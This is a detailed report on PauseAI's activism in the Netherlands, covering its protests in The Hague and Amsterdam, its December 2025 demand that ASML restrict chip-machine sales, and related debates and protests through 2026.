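# PauseAI Netherlands: protests and public actions in Amsterdam

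## PauseAI's start in the Netherlands and its protests in The Hague, 2023 to early 2025

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has chapters in about a dozen countries. Dutch supporters held their first protest in the Netherlands that summer in The Hague, the seat of government. PauseAI has documented only one street protest in Amsterdam, in December 2025, when supporters addressed the Dutch government and the chip-machine maker ASML (PauseAI, 2025). Nearly all the information about the Dutch protests comes from PauseAI or groups friendly to it, and attendance figures are rare.

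Meindertsma worked with databases before he turned to AI. He had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in decision-making, and ran Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data, according to a short biography from the podcast Clearer Thinking. He had also spent several years reading about AI safety. He said that lectures by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had influenced him, according to *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, van Heezik's 2023 article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. PauseAI's *About Us* traces the movement's start to the moment when he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI.

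In *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Khatsenkova (2023) interviewed him for the broadcaster Euronews that June, when the group had nearly 300 members. He told her he was "quite scared" and saw a real chance that within a couple of months someone would invent a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. This had not happened by November, when he thought, according to van Heezik, that an AI with the potential to end humanity might exist within a year.

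His more concrete worry did not depend on superintelligence. He told van Heezik that if an AI could find security holes better than a good hacker, anyone could write a virus that knocks out most of the world's devices, threatening the food supply and most jobs, which depend on the internet.

### What a pause would stop

PauseAI asks governments to sign a treaty that would ban training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause would have no fixed end date and could last decades. An earlier version of the demand included the word "temporary", but PauseAI removed it because some people read it as a prediction that the pause would be short.

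PauseAI says that a pause would exclude virtually all current AI systems, according to KarmActive's *PauseAI Protests Erupt Globally Calling for Halt on Advanced AI Development*. For example, an office could keep using its chatbot, but the company that made it could not train a stronger successor.

PauseAI wants the rules to apply before training starts, through regulation and limits on hardware, because once a dangerous capability exists, it is very hard to stop it from spreading. Journalists have sometimes reported a softer demand. In May 2024, protesters in London told TIME that development could continue if companies first let others test their models thoroughly. This differs somewhat from the demand in the treaty text, since passing a test is a lower bar than knowing how to build such a system safely.

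### Brussels, and the rules for protesters

PauseAI (2023) announced a protest at the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer in Brussels for 23 May 2023, from 11:45 to 13:00. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was racing Google and Anthropic to build stronger models. However, it demanded that governments, and the EU in particular, organise a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society is prepared.

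The press release, in Dutch and English, gave the reasons for starting with a summit. Companies would not stop voluntarily, because a firm that stopped would lose ground to its competitors, and no government wanted to be the first to pause. Countries therefore needed to reach an agreement, and someone had to bring them together. Meindertsma made the same case to Khatsenkova a few weeks later, when he asked for one government to organise the summit.

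PauseAI's own history lists Brussels as its first public action. An older PauseAI list of protests has two earlier entries, one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma's own group organised, but the list is not enough to confirm this. PauseAI's page about the Brussels protest gives no attendance figure.

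The Brussels announcement already linked to a code of conduct for protesters, and the restrictions have stayed tight since. The online magazine UnHerd reported that PauseAI does not allow civil resistance or direct action. For a demonstration at the European Parliament in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) promised a peaceful, lawful event with police authorisation and asked people to read the code before they came. On an undated sign-up page for a demonstration in Amsterdam, the PauseAI organiser also promised that the protest would have a permit and would not block traffic, and that there would be signs, water and snacks.

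Not everyone in the movement has been content with these rules. On the group's Discord server, some members discussed sit-ins at AI developers' headquarters, according to KarmActive. UnHerd followed an activist who met another man through PauseAI and bonded with him over the tactics the group forbids. The rules probably limit the group's publicity. A group that will not block a road or occupy a lobby has to get attention through large crowds, a well-chosen location or a good speaker, which was probably harder for PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, when it was a few months old.

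### The Hague, August and October 2023

PauseAI's first recorded street protest in the Netherlands took place on 11 August 2023. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group that worked mainly in Australia and promoted PauseAI's protests in its newsletter, announced that it would run from 16:00 to 17:00 at Wijnhaven in The Hague. PauseAI said in its index of pages that the protest was meant to demand a pause on dangerous AI development.

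Afterwards, Campaign for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the activists had called on their government to make reducing AI risks a priority. This is a much milder demand than a pause, though the speeches could easily have included both. The activists also handed out flyers and talked with residents. Campaign for AI Safety, an ally of the activists, called the speeches "impactful" but did not say how many people attended.

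PauseAI planned another protest in The Hague for ten weeks later, as part of an international protest day, when PauseAI groups in several countries protest together. The occasion was the first government summit on AI, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. PauseAI had spent the spring asking for a summit, and its demands now turned to what the people invited should do there.

For the 21 October protest, PauseAI (2023) called on policymakers to forbid companies to build a superintelligence, on companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and on summit guests to put safety above economic growth. It believed that many of the companies were frightened of their own product and stuck in a race. In the press release, Meindertsma praised Britain for taking the lead but saw no sense of urgency. He said that forecasters asked in 2020 had expected human-level AI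 in 2055, and that the average prediction had since moved to 2026. Matt Clifford, the British government's representative for the summit, had already called a pause premature and did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting.

PauseAI's announcement included two different lists of cities for the day. The sign-up list had seven cities in six countries. The press release had eight cities in eight countries, with Boston removed and Berlin and Jerusalem added. Both lists included The Hague, but without a street or square. PauseAI predicted the largest protest for an AI moratorium so far "by a wide margin", but gave no number.

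It is less clear what happened in The Hague that Saturday. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported afterwards that people around the world had joined the protests and referred readers to LinkedIn for the speeches, but it gave no total and did not mention the Dutch event. Some people probably did gather in The Hague, since it was on both lists and the protests went ahead elsewhere, but it is not known how many came or which building they stood in front of.

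### The protest days of 2024 and February 2025

There is no evidence of a protest in Amsterdam or any other Dutch city for the next three international protest days. The evidence that none took place is also weak and differs by date.

On 13 May 2024, ahead of the second AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI groups protested in thirteen countries. Gordon (2024) named six of them in the TIME article *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*: the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. PauseAI names the same six in its own history. The Netherlands could be one of the other seven. An early draft of the announcement by PauseAI (2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin, so it doesn't help identify the rest, but its demands were almost word for word those of the previous October. The protests were small. TIME counted about 20 people in London, where PauseAI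 had protested repeatedly, and the English-language press could easily have missed a Dutch group of half a dozen.

There is even less information about November 2024. The PauseAI index lists an international protest that month, with the usual demand for a pause, but doesn't list any cities.

The Paris summit of February 2025 is the best documented of the three. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed 18 places for 7 to 11 February, from Paris and New York to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. They included three cities in Norway but none in the Netherlands, where the movement began. The nearest listed protest for Dutch supporters was in Brussels. The organisers were still inviting people to add their own city, so a Dutch entry may have been added later. Even so, the lack of a Dutch entry is stronger evidence that there was no Dutch protest than it is for 2024, because this list was meant to be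 complete enough for people to find a protest near them.

PauseAI's demands had also changed. It now asked delegates to make safety the focus of the summit, whose agenda had drifted towards innovation and the future of work. It also asked them to work on treaties that would restrain AI companies and to plan international bodies that could enforce those treaties.

The Dutch protests are missing possibly because the people who might have organised them were busy running the international movement. All three members of PauseAI's global board are Dutch, including its chair, Meindertsma, while a Dutch chapter was still taking shape in 2026. No source gives this explanation.

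### Dutch press coverage, 2023 to mid-2025

Dutch journalists covered PauseAI in these years, but they focused mostly on its founder, Meindertsma. The Netherlands and Belgium section of PauseAI's press page lists a piece in the national daily AD, two in the newspaper NRC (one from 2023 and a 2024 interview with three members), and interviews with Meindertsma in De Groene Amsterdammer and the regional Leidsch Dagblad. It also lists a debate night in Den Bosch, a podcast, a talk show and a 2025 interview in Doorbraak. None of these entries is labelled as coverage of a protest, though the AD and 2023 NRC entries have no description, so one of them may have covered a protest in The Hague. The page's British section, by contrast, includes local papers such as the Islington Tribune and the Camden New Journal for their reports on protests at DeepMind and Bletchley Park.

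The article in De Groene was much less friendly than the word "interview" suggests. Van Heezik investigated the wider movement that warns of human extinction through AI, its funding by technology billionaires and its influence on British and American policy. Meindertsma was one of many sources. The article appeared on 30 November 2023, less than six weeks after the second date in The Hague. Van Heezik illustrated PauseAI's growth with the protests in San Francisco and London but did not mention the Dutch ones.

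His main critic was Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft, who argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does and gives technology companies a convenient way to delay regulation. Dobbe also saw no scientific evidence for the extinction scenarios and doubted that anyone can build safety into a system. He said there is no safe atom bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how and where people use a thing.

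Van Heezik also cited critics from abroad. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had said that mythological risks invite solutions that exist only in a fantasy world. The researchers Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender had attacked the March 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause, for ignoring exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. In Khatsenkova's Euronews report, Whittaker also mocked the one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by 350 AI executives and researchers. She was not talking about PauseAI in either article.

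The charge of helping companies avoid regulation fits the British government of the time, which wanted research first and was in no hurry to write rules. It fits PauseAI poorly, because the group wants to forbid companies to train their next model and had itself complained in its October announcement that politicians mostly met the heads of AI companies. Dobbe's point about evidence is harder to answer. Meindertsma responded by asking how much the lack of proof matters when the stakes are this high. He considered the scenarios conceivable, and for him that was reason enough for research and precaution. This is a good argument for research, but a worldwide halt is a much larger demand to make on the same grounds.

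Van Heezik also described a Dutch petition of June 2023, "Politiek, neem controle over AI" (roughly, "Politicians, take control of AI"), which Meindertsma had helped to start. His first draft gave more space to extinction, but he shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because he expected that more people would sign. Well-known columnists such as Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck signed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the technology institute Waag Futurelab still refused, which van Heezik attributed to such organisations' strong aversion to the subject. Meindertsma saw no conflict between concern about extinction and concern about the other harms, but the refusals suggest that PauseAI could not count on the support of established technology critics in the Netherlands.

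The only recorded PauseAI appearance in Amsterdam from this period was an indoor talk at the debate centre Pakhuis de Zwijger. The centre's announcement, *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma*, describes an evening where he would discuss his work and how worried listeners could become activists themselves. The host was the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks. Its director, Otto Barten, now sits on PauseAI's board. The talk ran from 19:30 to 20:30, with drinks afterwards. The announcement gives no year, but it mentions that NRC had written about Meindertsma and other activists the month before, which could refer to either the 2023 article or the 2024 interview.

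## The Amsterdam protest of December 2025 and its demand on ASML

On Saturday 13 December 2025, PauseAI supporters gathered in Amsterdam to make a demand of the Dutch government and ASML, the company whose machines print the circuits of the world's most advanced chips. Around 25 people came, according to PauseAI, whose brief account is the only known record of the protest. PauseAI did not give the exact location, name the organisers or any speakers, or describe the signs. An undated PauseAI sign-up page mentions a permit and lists Benjamin Schmidt as host, but it could be for another event. Schmidt wrote about the race between the United States and China and the need for a treaty, but did not mention ASML.

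*Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a PauseAI newsletter from before the protest, explains that the group chose the Netherlands because both PauseAI and ASML began there. The group also hoped that media coverage would show people how fragile the supply chain for AI chips is, and therefore how feasible a global treaty would be. The newsletter does not explain why the protest was in Amsterdam. ASML has its headquarters in Veldhoven, in the south of the country, and the government sits in The Hague, where PauseAI had protested in 2023. Amsterdam may have been the easiest place to attract volunteers and journalists.

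There is no known Dutch or foreign news report of the protest, and no known response from ASML or the government. PauseAI had reason to hope for more coverage, since French media had published about 30 articles on the protests of its French chapter, which Fournes had led.

ASML had heard the basic worry before. *If superintelligence happens, how can we get it right?* (Hofman, 2015), a story on the company's own website, quoted the AI researcher Pim Haselager as saying, with a wink, that ASML "would surely carry part of the blame" if superintelligence took over.

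### The demand

PauseAI wanted the government to let ASML supply only customers who meet three conditions:

- They commit to a moratorium on superintelligence in a binding agreement.
- They let an independent regulatory commission check that they keep to it.
- They demand the same from their own business customers.

PauseAI said that this would leave room for useful AI, such as medical research and climate modelling.

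Others had already seen ASML as a way to influence AI development. The newsletter Slow Boring suggested the company as a possible target for people who worried about AI but didn't know whom to regulate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, pointed out that the EU has two irreplaceable suppliers, ASML and the German optics maker Zeiss.

PauseAI did not specify what moratorium customers would commit to or who would check that they kept to it. No moratorium exists yet, so ASML would have to write one into its contracts or stop selling until governments agreed on a treaty. Before the protest, PauseAI asked for an independent Dutch regulator, and afterwards it wrote of a commission without saying whose. A Dutch regulator would have no automatic right to inspect a factory in Taiwan or a data centre in Texas.

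The third condition matters most, because ASML sells to chipmakers and not to the companies that train AI models. Suppose that ASML sells one of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that is its biggest EUV client, according to The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024). PauseAI did not spell out the legal steps, but the condition would have to travel roughly like this:

1. ASML sells the machine to TSMC. The Dutch export licence, the sales contract or both could contain the condition. TSMC does not build superintelligence, so its own promise would cost it little. Its promise about its customers would cost it a lot.
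2. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which designs them but has no factories. The manufacturing contract would have to bind Nvidia. A Dutch export licence would not cover this sale, because the chips go from Taiwan to buyers elsewhere.
3. Nvidia sells the chips to the owner of a data centre, often through a company that builds servers. Every sales contract along the way would need the same clause.
4. The data centre rents out computing power to an AI developer. The rental agreement would have to forbid the training of a superintelligence and let inspectors see what the developer is running.

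Only the last contract binds the company that PauseAI wants to stop. If that company broke its promise, ASML could only threaten TSMC, which would have to threaten Nvidia, and so on down the chain. The chain is shorter for a company like Google, which designs chips and trains models. AI chips also need fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. These companies use EUV machines too, so ASML would have to put the same terms to them.

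### PauseAI's claims about ASML

PauseAI supported its demand by claiming that ASML has no competitor, already blocks exports to China and Russia, and can switch off its machines remotely.

The first claim is correct. ASML is the only company that has mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, according to the Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). An EUV machine costs about $250 million. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing a plasma that emits EUV light, which mirrors then focus. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and chips made with the technology became commercially available almost two decades later.

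PauseAI also made the stronger claim that there is no quick path to superintelligence without ASML, which is harder to establish. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a longer plan that volunteers wrote for the AI Safety Camp 2025, acknowledges that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC already produces AI chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC has to throw away many of these chips, which makes the route slow and expensive.

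The second claim is partly right, but PauseAI credited ASML with a decision the Dutch government made. The government approved a licence to export EUV technology to China in 2018, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, and American officials began lobbying against it the same year. The United States had no formal means of stopping the sale, van Gerven pointed out in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. It relied on persuasion, including during a White House visit by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. Shortly after that visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that restrictions on EUV sales date from 2019, and says it has never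 shipped an EUV machine to China.

China can still buy some of the older DUV machines. The Netherlands tightened its controls on the more advanced models in September 2023 and partly revoked a licence for two of them later that year (DutchNews.nl, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). A year later, the government also took over from the United States the licensing of two less advanced models (ASML, 2024). Even so, ASML expects China to account for around 20% of its sales in 2026 (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). PauseAI gave no source for its claim about Russia, but it is plausible because the EU has banned exports of advanced technology to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though governments made that decision too.

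The evidence for a remote shutdown is much weaker. PauseAI stated as fact that ASML can do this, and wrote in *Building the Pause Button* that the pause button is in some ways "already built". The claim comes from a May 2024 Bloomberg story, which also ran in the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML declined to comment when The Register asked about a "kill switch", and it is not clear how one would work.

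ASML did confirm to The Register that its machines need a lot of maintenance. Withholding engineers and spare parts would therefore stop them more slowly, but nobody disputes that it would work. Either method would stop production of harmless chips along with dangerous ones, because TSMC uses EUV machines to make chips for Apple as well as Nvidia.

### What an export licence can do

The Dutch government already has a say over ASML's sales to TSMC because EUV machines need an export licence. They count as dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. WorldECR (2020) reported that EUV technology is on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between some 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods.

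An EU regulation lists dual-use goods, and national governments decide on export licence applications. They consider what the buyer will do with the goods and whether the goods could end up with someone else, and they can refuse a licence, revoke it or attach conditions. A government can also impose controls on goods outside the EU list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with DUV machines in 2023. Sales to a factory inside the EU generally need no export licence.

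Dutch officials handle few enough licence applications to examine each one closely. After the DUV rules took effect, they expected around 20 in 2024, Sterling reported for Reuters. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then trade minister, wrote that the government would weigh "the risk of undesirable end use" when reviewing licences, according to Tech Monitor.

Van Leeuwen wrote about "undesirable end use" in the context of China's military development, the kind of risk that export controls exist for. A minister could try to stretch the phrase to cover training a superintelligence, but ASML would have a good case in court as long as no treaty or Dutch law forbids the training.

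A licence would also do less than PauseAI wants. The government could make TSMC promise to pass on the condition, and refuse to let it have the next machine if it broke that promise. This would give the Netherlands leverage over TSMC, which keeps building factories, but no direct authority over Nvidia or an AI developer. Outsiders would struggle to check any of this, because the government does not discuss individual licences. It did not answer when a member of parliament asked whether the Netherlands had revoked ASML's licence at America's request.

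### Objections to the demand

PauseAI did not write *Building the Pause Button* as a defence of the Amsterdam demand, but parts of it respond to the obvious objections.

A condition on new sales comes too late for the machines already running in Taiwan and the chips already in data centres. PauseAI proposes that governments list every company and data centre that has AI chips and require them to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. The chip would stop working after a certain amount of computation unless its owner had a licence, and a central authority would hold the keys. PauseAI thinks a simple version could be ready within a year. The plan could work without ASML, but Nvidia and chip owners worldwide would have to cooperate, so it belongs in a treaty rather than a Dutch export licence. Some activists want to go further. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*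 argues for getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them, partly to avoid the surveillance needed to control them.

AI developers are also not ASML's customers, which makes it hard to know what they do with the chips. PauseAI argues that large training runs are difficult to hide. Training GPT-4, for example, took 25,000 Nvidia chips at about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. The group lists ten ways to detect such a run, including satellite images, electricity use, customs data, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories and AI companies. It acknowledges that a data centre can hide its power use among other heavy users, and that an owner can disable a chip's location tracking or feed it false data.

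RCR Wireless' *ASML's warning for Europe* is more pessimistic. It argues that any attempt to steer the flow of chips is "impotent" because no country has a stake in every layer of the AI supply chain. This is too strong, since people close to China's chip programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country down for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. But keeping a machine the size of a school bus out of a country is much easier than controlling how a chip is used several contracts later.

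The demand could be very costly for the Dutch economy, since ASML is the country's most valuable listed company. In the third quarter of 2026 it had record sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, which Quell attributes to demand for AI. ASML has said that it can absorb the restrictions on China because other customers will buy the machines instead, but PauseAI's terms apply to every customer. A 2026 opinion piece called for an EU export ban on ASML's machines. *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, published by the news site AInauten, objected that such a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States.

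PauseAI gives no estimate of the cost to the Netherlands. As it said in its Brussels announcement, it does not expect any country to pause alone, which is also a good reason not to ask the Netherlands to go first. The demand makes more sense as publicity for a treaty, one of the aims in the newsletter, than as a policy for the Dutch government to adopt alone.

The Netherlands would also have to stand up to the United States. American pressure on ASML has so far been about China. The MATCH Act, a bill members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones or face US restrictions, according to Silicon Canals. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

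The Dutch government has tried to stay on good terms with Washington while resisting the MATCH Act. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, on a trip mainly intended for lobbying against the act, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). By November he was telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". PauseAI's terms would fall most heavily on American companies such as Nvidia and its customers, and American politicians could give the Dutch the same answer. PauseAI's only reply to this is its general case for an international agreement.

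China's own EUV programme could eventually make the plan pointless. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* describes the Chinese machine maker SMEE as generations behind, with DUV machines stuck at an old standard and no EUV machine. Five days after the protest, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light. It had not produced a working chip. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, the Dutch trade journalist van Gerven (2025) called "prototype" a generous word for a factory-sized machine that emits light. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

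China has made more progress with DUV, the older technology. In July 2026 it started mass production of its own advanced DUV machines, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts and said it would need three to five years to bring it to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and its performance is far below what a chip factory needs. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

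ASML's monopoly will therefore probably last into the 2030s. Control over the company could help start a pause but probably could not sustain one for decades.

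## Meetings, protest plans and other AI protests in Amsterdam in 2026

In the months after the December protest, PauseAI's Dutch supporters worked to build an organisation. They announced two meetings in Amsterdam in the first half of 2026, and one supporter gave a public talk there. PauseAI may also have planned a second street protest in the city, but there is no sign that it took place. Other groups held the AI protest that made the news in Amsterdam that year, occupying the building site of a Microsoft data centre in November.

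### Two meetings and a talk

PauseAI began the year with a meeting, the *2026 Kickstart*, at the office of Effective Altruism Netherlands, the Dutch branch of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anyone interested in AI safety could attend. The group planned a 15-minute talk by Meindertsma, half an hour on its goals for 2026 and half an hour on next steps, followed by drinks at a café. It also hoped to agree on a working structure for the Dutch chapter. By 23 January, 11 people had signed up. It is not known how many came or what they decided.

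In February, PauseAI listed national leaders for twelve countries, including Kenya, Serbia and Sweden, but none for the Netherlands.

In spring, Marnix van der Schoot of PauseAI spoke at the University of Amsterdam's Roeterseiland campus. Effective Altruism Amsterdam, a local group of students and young professionals, hosted the talk. Its announcement, *Should we pause AI?*, listed the topics as recent developments, the case for a pause and a realistic strategy for getting one. It opened with a warning that a very capable AI was finding vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, which put major parts of the internet at risk. Meindertsma had described a similar danger in 2023, when it was still hypothetical. A discussion and drinks followed the talk.

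According to the event page, 18 people "went". This is the only possible attendance figure for any of the three events, but the site may have relabelled the sign-ups after the event.

PauseAI NL called its second meeting a "foundational event" and held it at the same office as the first. *PauseAI NL foundational event + Drinks!*, a listing on SomoEventFinder, gives the date as Thursday 14 May, from 11:00 to 18:00, but carries a warning that its details may be wrong. Raphaël Weuts, a specialist in European AI law, was to present his book by video link. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, was to teach people remotely how to pitch to different audiences. Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany was to attend in person and describe his talks with politicians.

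The rest of the programme was a brainstorm on the chapter's goals and a "clarification" of its structure. Both had been on the agenda in January, so the first meeting probably did not settle them. Eight people had signed up by 9 May, five days before the event, but there is no attendance figure.

### An undated plan for a protest

Schmidt is also listed as the host on the undated sign-up page for an Amsterdam protest for a treaty that would ban superhuman AI until it can be made safely. According to the page, details of the location and the action would follow.

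The announcement could be an early one for the December 2025 protest, but a later plan is more likely. On 5 April 2026, PauseAI's sign-up page was still open for registration and showed one person as "going". On the same website, the page for van der Schoot's talk had changed to "Past Event" by 24 April, so a page for a December protest should have changed by April too. The demands also differ, since PauseAI aimed the December protest at the Dutch government and ASML, and Schmidt mentioned neither. None of this is proof, because an organiser can enter the wrong date or leave an old page unfinished.

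If the protest was a later plan, PauseAI may have dropped it. Schmidt was due in Amsterdam for the May meeting, which would have been a convenient time for a protest, but nothing links the plan to that meeting. There is no known PauseAI street protest in Amsterdam between June and early December 2026 either.

### Larger protests in other cities

PauseAI's protests elsewhere in Europe were much larger than the one in Amsterdam, where it counted around 25 people. In London on 28 February, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report by the news site Transformer, also estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, a new British group that organised the march with PauseAI, put the day's total at 500, including attendance at a discussion meeting afterwards. A PauseAI protest in London the previous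 summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

The autumn protests came after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 1 November, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, the day before a German government summit on digital policy, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). They wanted Germany to start negotiations with other EU countries and partners such as Britain on an international AI treaty.

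Three weeks later, hundreds of people marched from the BBC to Downing Street in London, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The only more precise figure, around 1,000, comes from Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), an article on a minor news site. On 5 December, several hundred people came to a protest by the Swedish chapter in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish news reports.

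Stockholm is the most useful comparison because it is about the same size as Amsterdam. But the two protests were a year apart, and a turnout of 25 was not unusually low for PauseAI in 2025. The bigger difference is that Amsterdam had no known PauseAI protest in autumn 2026, when other chapters were attracting their largest crowds.

### Why so few people came

PauseAI's British chapter attributes small crowds to public opinion. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes concern about AI as a bell curve on which only a small part of the population is yet concerned enough to act, with more people reaching that point as AI improves. Attendance at the chapter's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, which the review presents as evidence that a mass movement is possible. Attendance in London has grown at least that fast, doubling about every five months between February and November if Mills's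 figure of 1,000 is right. But the London figures come from a short series of protests with different co-organisers, and the theory does not explain why Amsterdam has not seen the same growth.

An older explanation is that the protesters lacked political allies. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, written in 2023, compared them with campaigners against genetically modified crops and considered the lack of allies a key hindrance. This was less true by the autumn of 2026. PauseAI Deutschland pointed to a cross-party bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence, and to a declaration on controlling the most advanced AI models that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed in September. The Dutch government published the declaration on its website, though a declaration about control falls far short of support for a pause.

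Schmidt found that most people were not interested. He gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist after AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction system, convinced him that uncontrollable AI might be close. He had assumed that other people would deal with the problem, but the fear of a superior machine remained a niche concern, according to *PauseAI* (2026), a profile in the German local newspaper Walsroder Zeitung. The newspaper described a PauseAI rally in Berlin that September as one of the first of its kind in Germany.

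PauseAI's leaders also blame people who share their worries. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have badly neglected building a popular movement, although it could make regulation more likely to succeed. This neglect seems the best explanation for the situation in Amsterdam. The British chapter costs around £100,000 a year to run. The German chapter has 15 local groups and has been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January. The Dutch chapter was still working out its structure in May.

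### The September warnings and Bits of Freedom

In September 2026, fear of losing control over AI became a major news story in the Netherlands. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. In *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026), the current affairs programme EenVandaag asked whether his concerns were justified. The AI expert Jarno Duursma told the programme that even he found the situation unnerving.

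Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of other American AI companies supported him. NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* presented this as a call for a pause. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a professor of AI and robot law, was unimpressed, and the headline compared the plan to allowing America to have nuclear weapons but not the rest of the world. Dutch audiences were therefore hearing about a pause from the head of a company that PauseAI wants to restrain, which made the idea easier to dismiss as a way for the leading companies to protect their position.

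The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had refused to sign Meindertsma's petition in 2023, had a different objection. In *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), its policy adviser Nadia Benaissa called the reaction to the warnings "hysteria". AI was already killing some people, she wrote, so people seemed worried mostly about the word "all" in the claim that it would kill us all. Her examples were Israeli autonomous weapons in Gaza and American air strikes in Iran, for which she said AI from Palantir and Anthropic had picked thousands of targets. In her view, the company leaders had no problem with dangerous AI until it might turn on them.

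Benaissa also said that data centres used scarce water while the Dutch government asked people to keep their showers under five minutes, and that students were handing their thinking over to AI. Her main political complaint was that the EU's AI Act would not apply in full until August 2028 and did not cover military use. She blamed the delay partly on lobbying by American technology companies.

She was criticising company leaders and did not mention PauseAI, but her argument also applies to a movement that campaigns mainly on extinction. As far as is known, PauseAI has not replied to her article, but its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had addressed the general objection at the London march in February. He told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, from safety and ethics to labour and human dignity, and had all reached the conclusion to "slow down". PauseAI had organised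 the march with groups that focus on existing harms, and people affected by AI systems gave speeches. Tavera spoke about the dangers of autonomous weapons, which Benaissa would also raise seven months later.

This is a good answer to the charge that PauseAI ignores people whom AI already harms, but it is weaker on how to help them. A pause would leave virtually all current systems running, including weapons that already work. Benaissa wants laws that cover such uses. The two demands are compatible, and PauseAI also wants binding rules, but a pause would not give Bits of Freedom most of what it is asking for.

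### The occupation of Microsoft's data centre site

On Friday 6 November 2026, activists broke into the site on Plimsollweg, in the west of Amsterdam, where Pure DC is building a €1 billion data centre for Microsoft. The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas (roughly, "Push Back") had called the action, and Extinction Rebellion and other groups joined, according to *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Critics say the project gets round a 2022 national ban on very large data centres because on paper it is three smaller ones.

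According to Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026), activists used ladders to climb the fence at a Microsoft data centre construction site, cut a hole in the fence and hung a banner reading "down with datacentre, fuck AI" from a crane. The mayor had banned the action. Riot police used batons and pepper spray. Dozens of activists had already occupied the same site in June.

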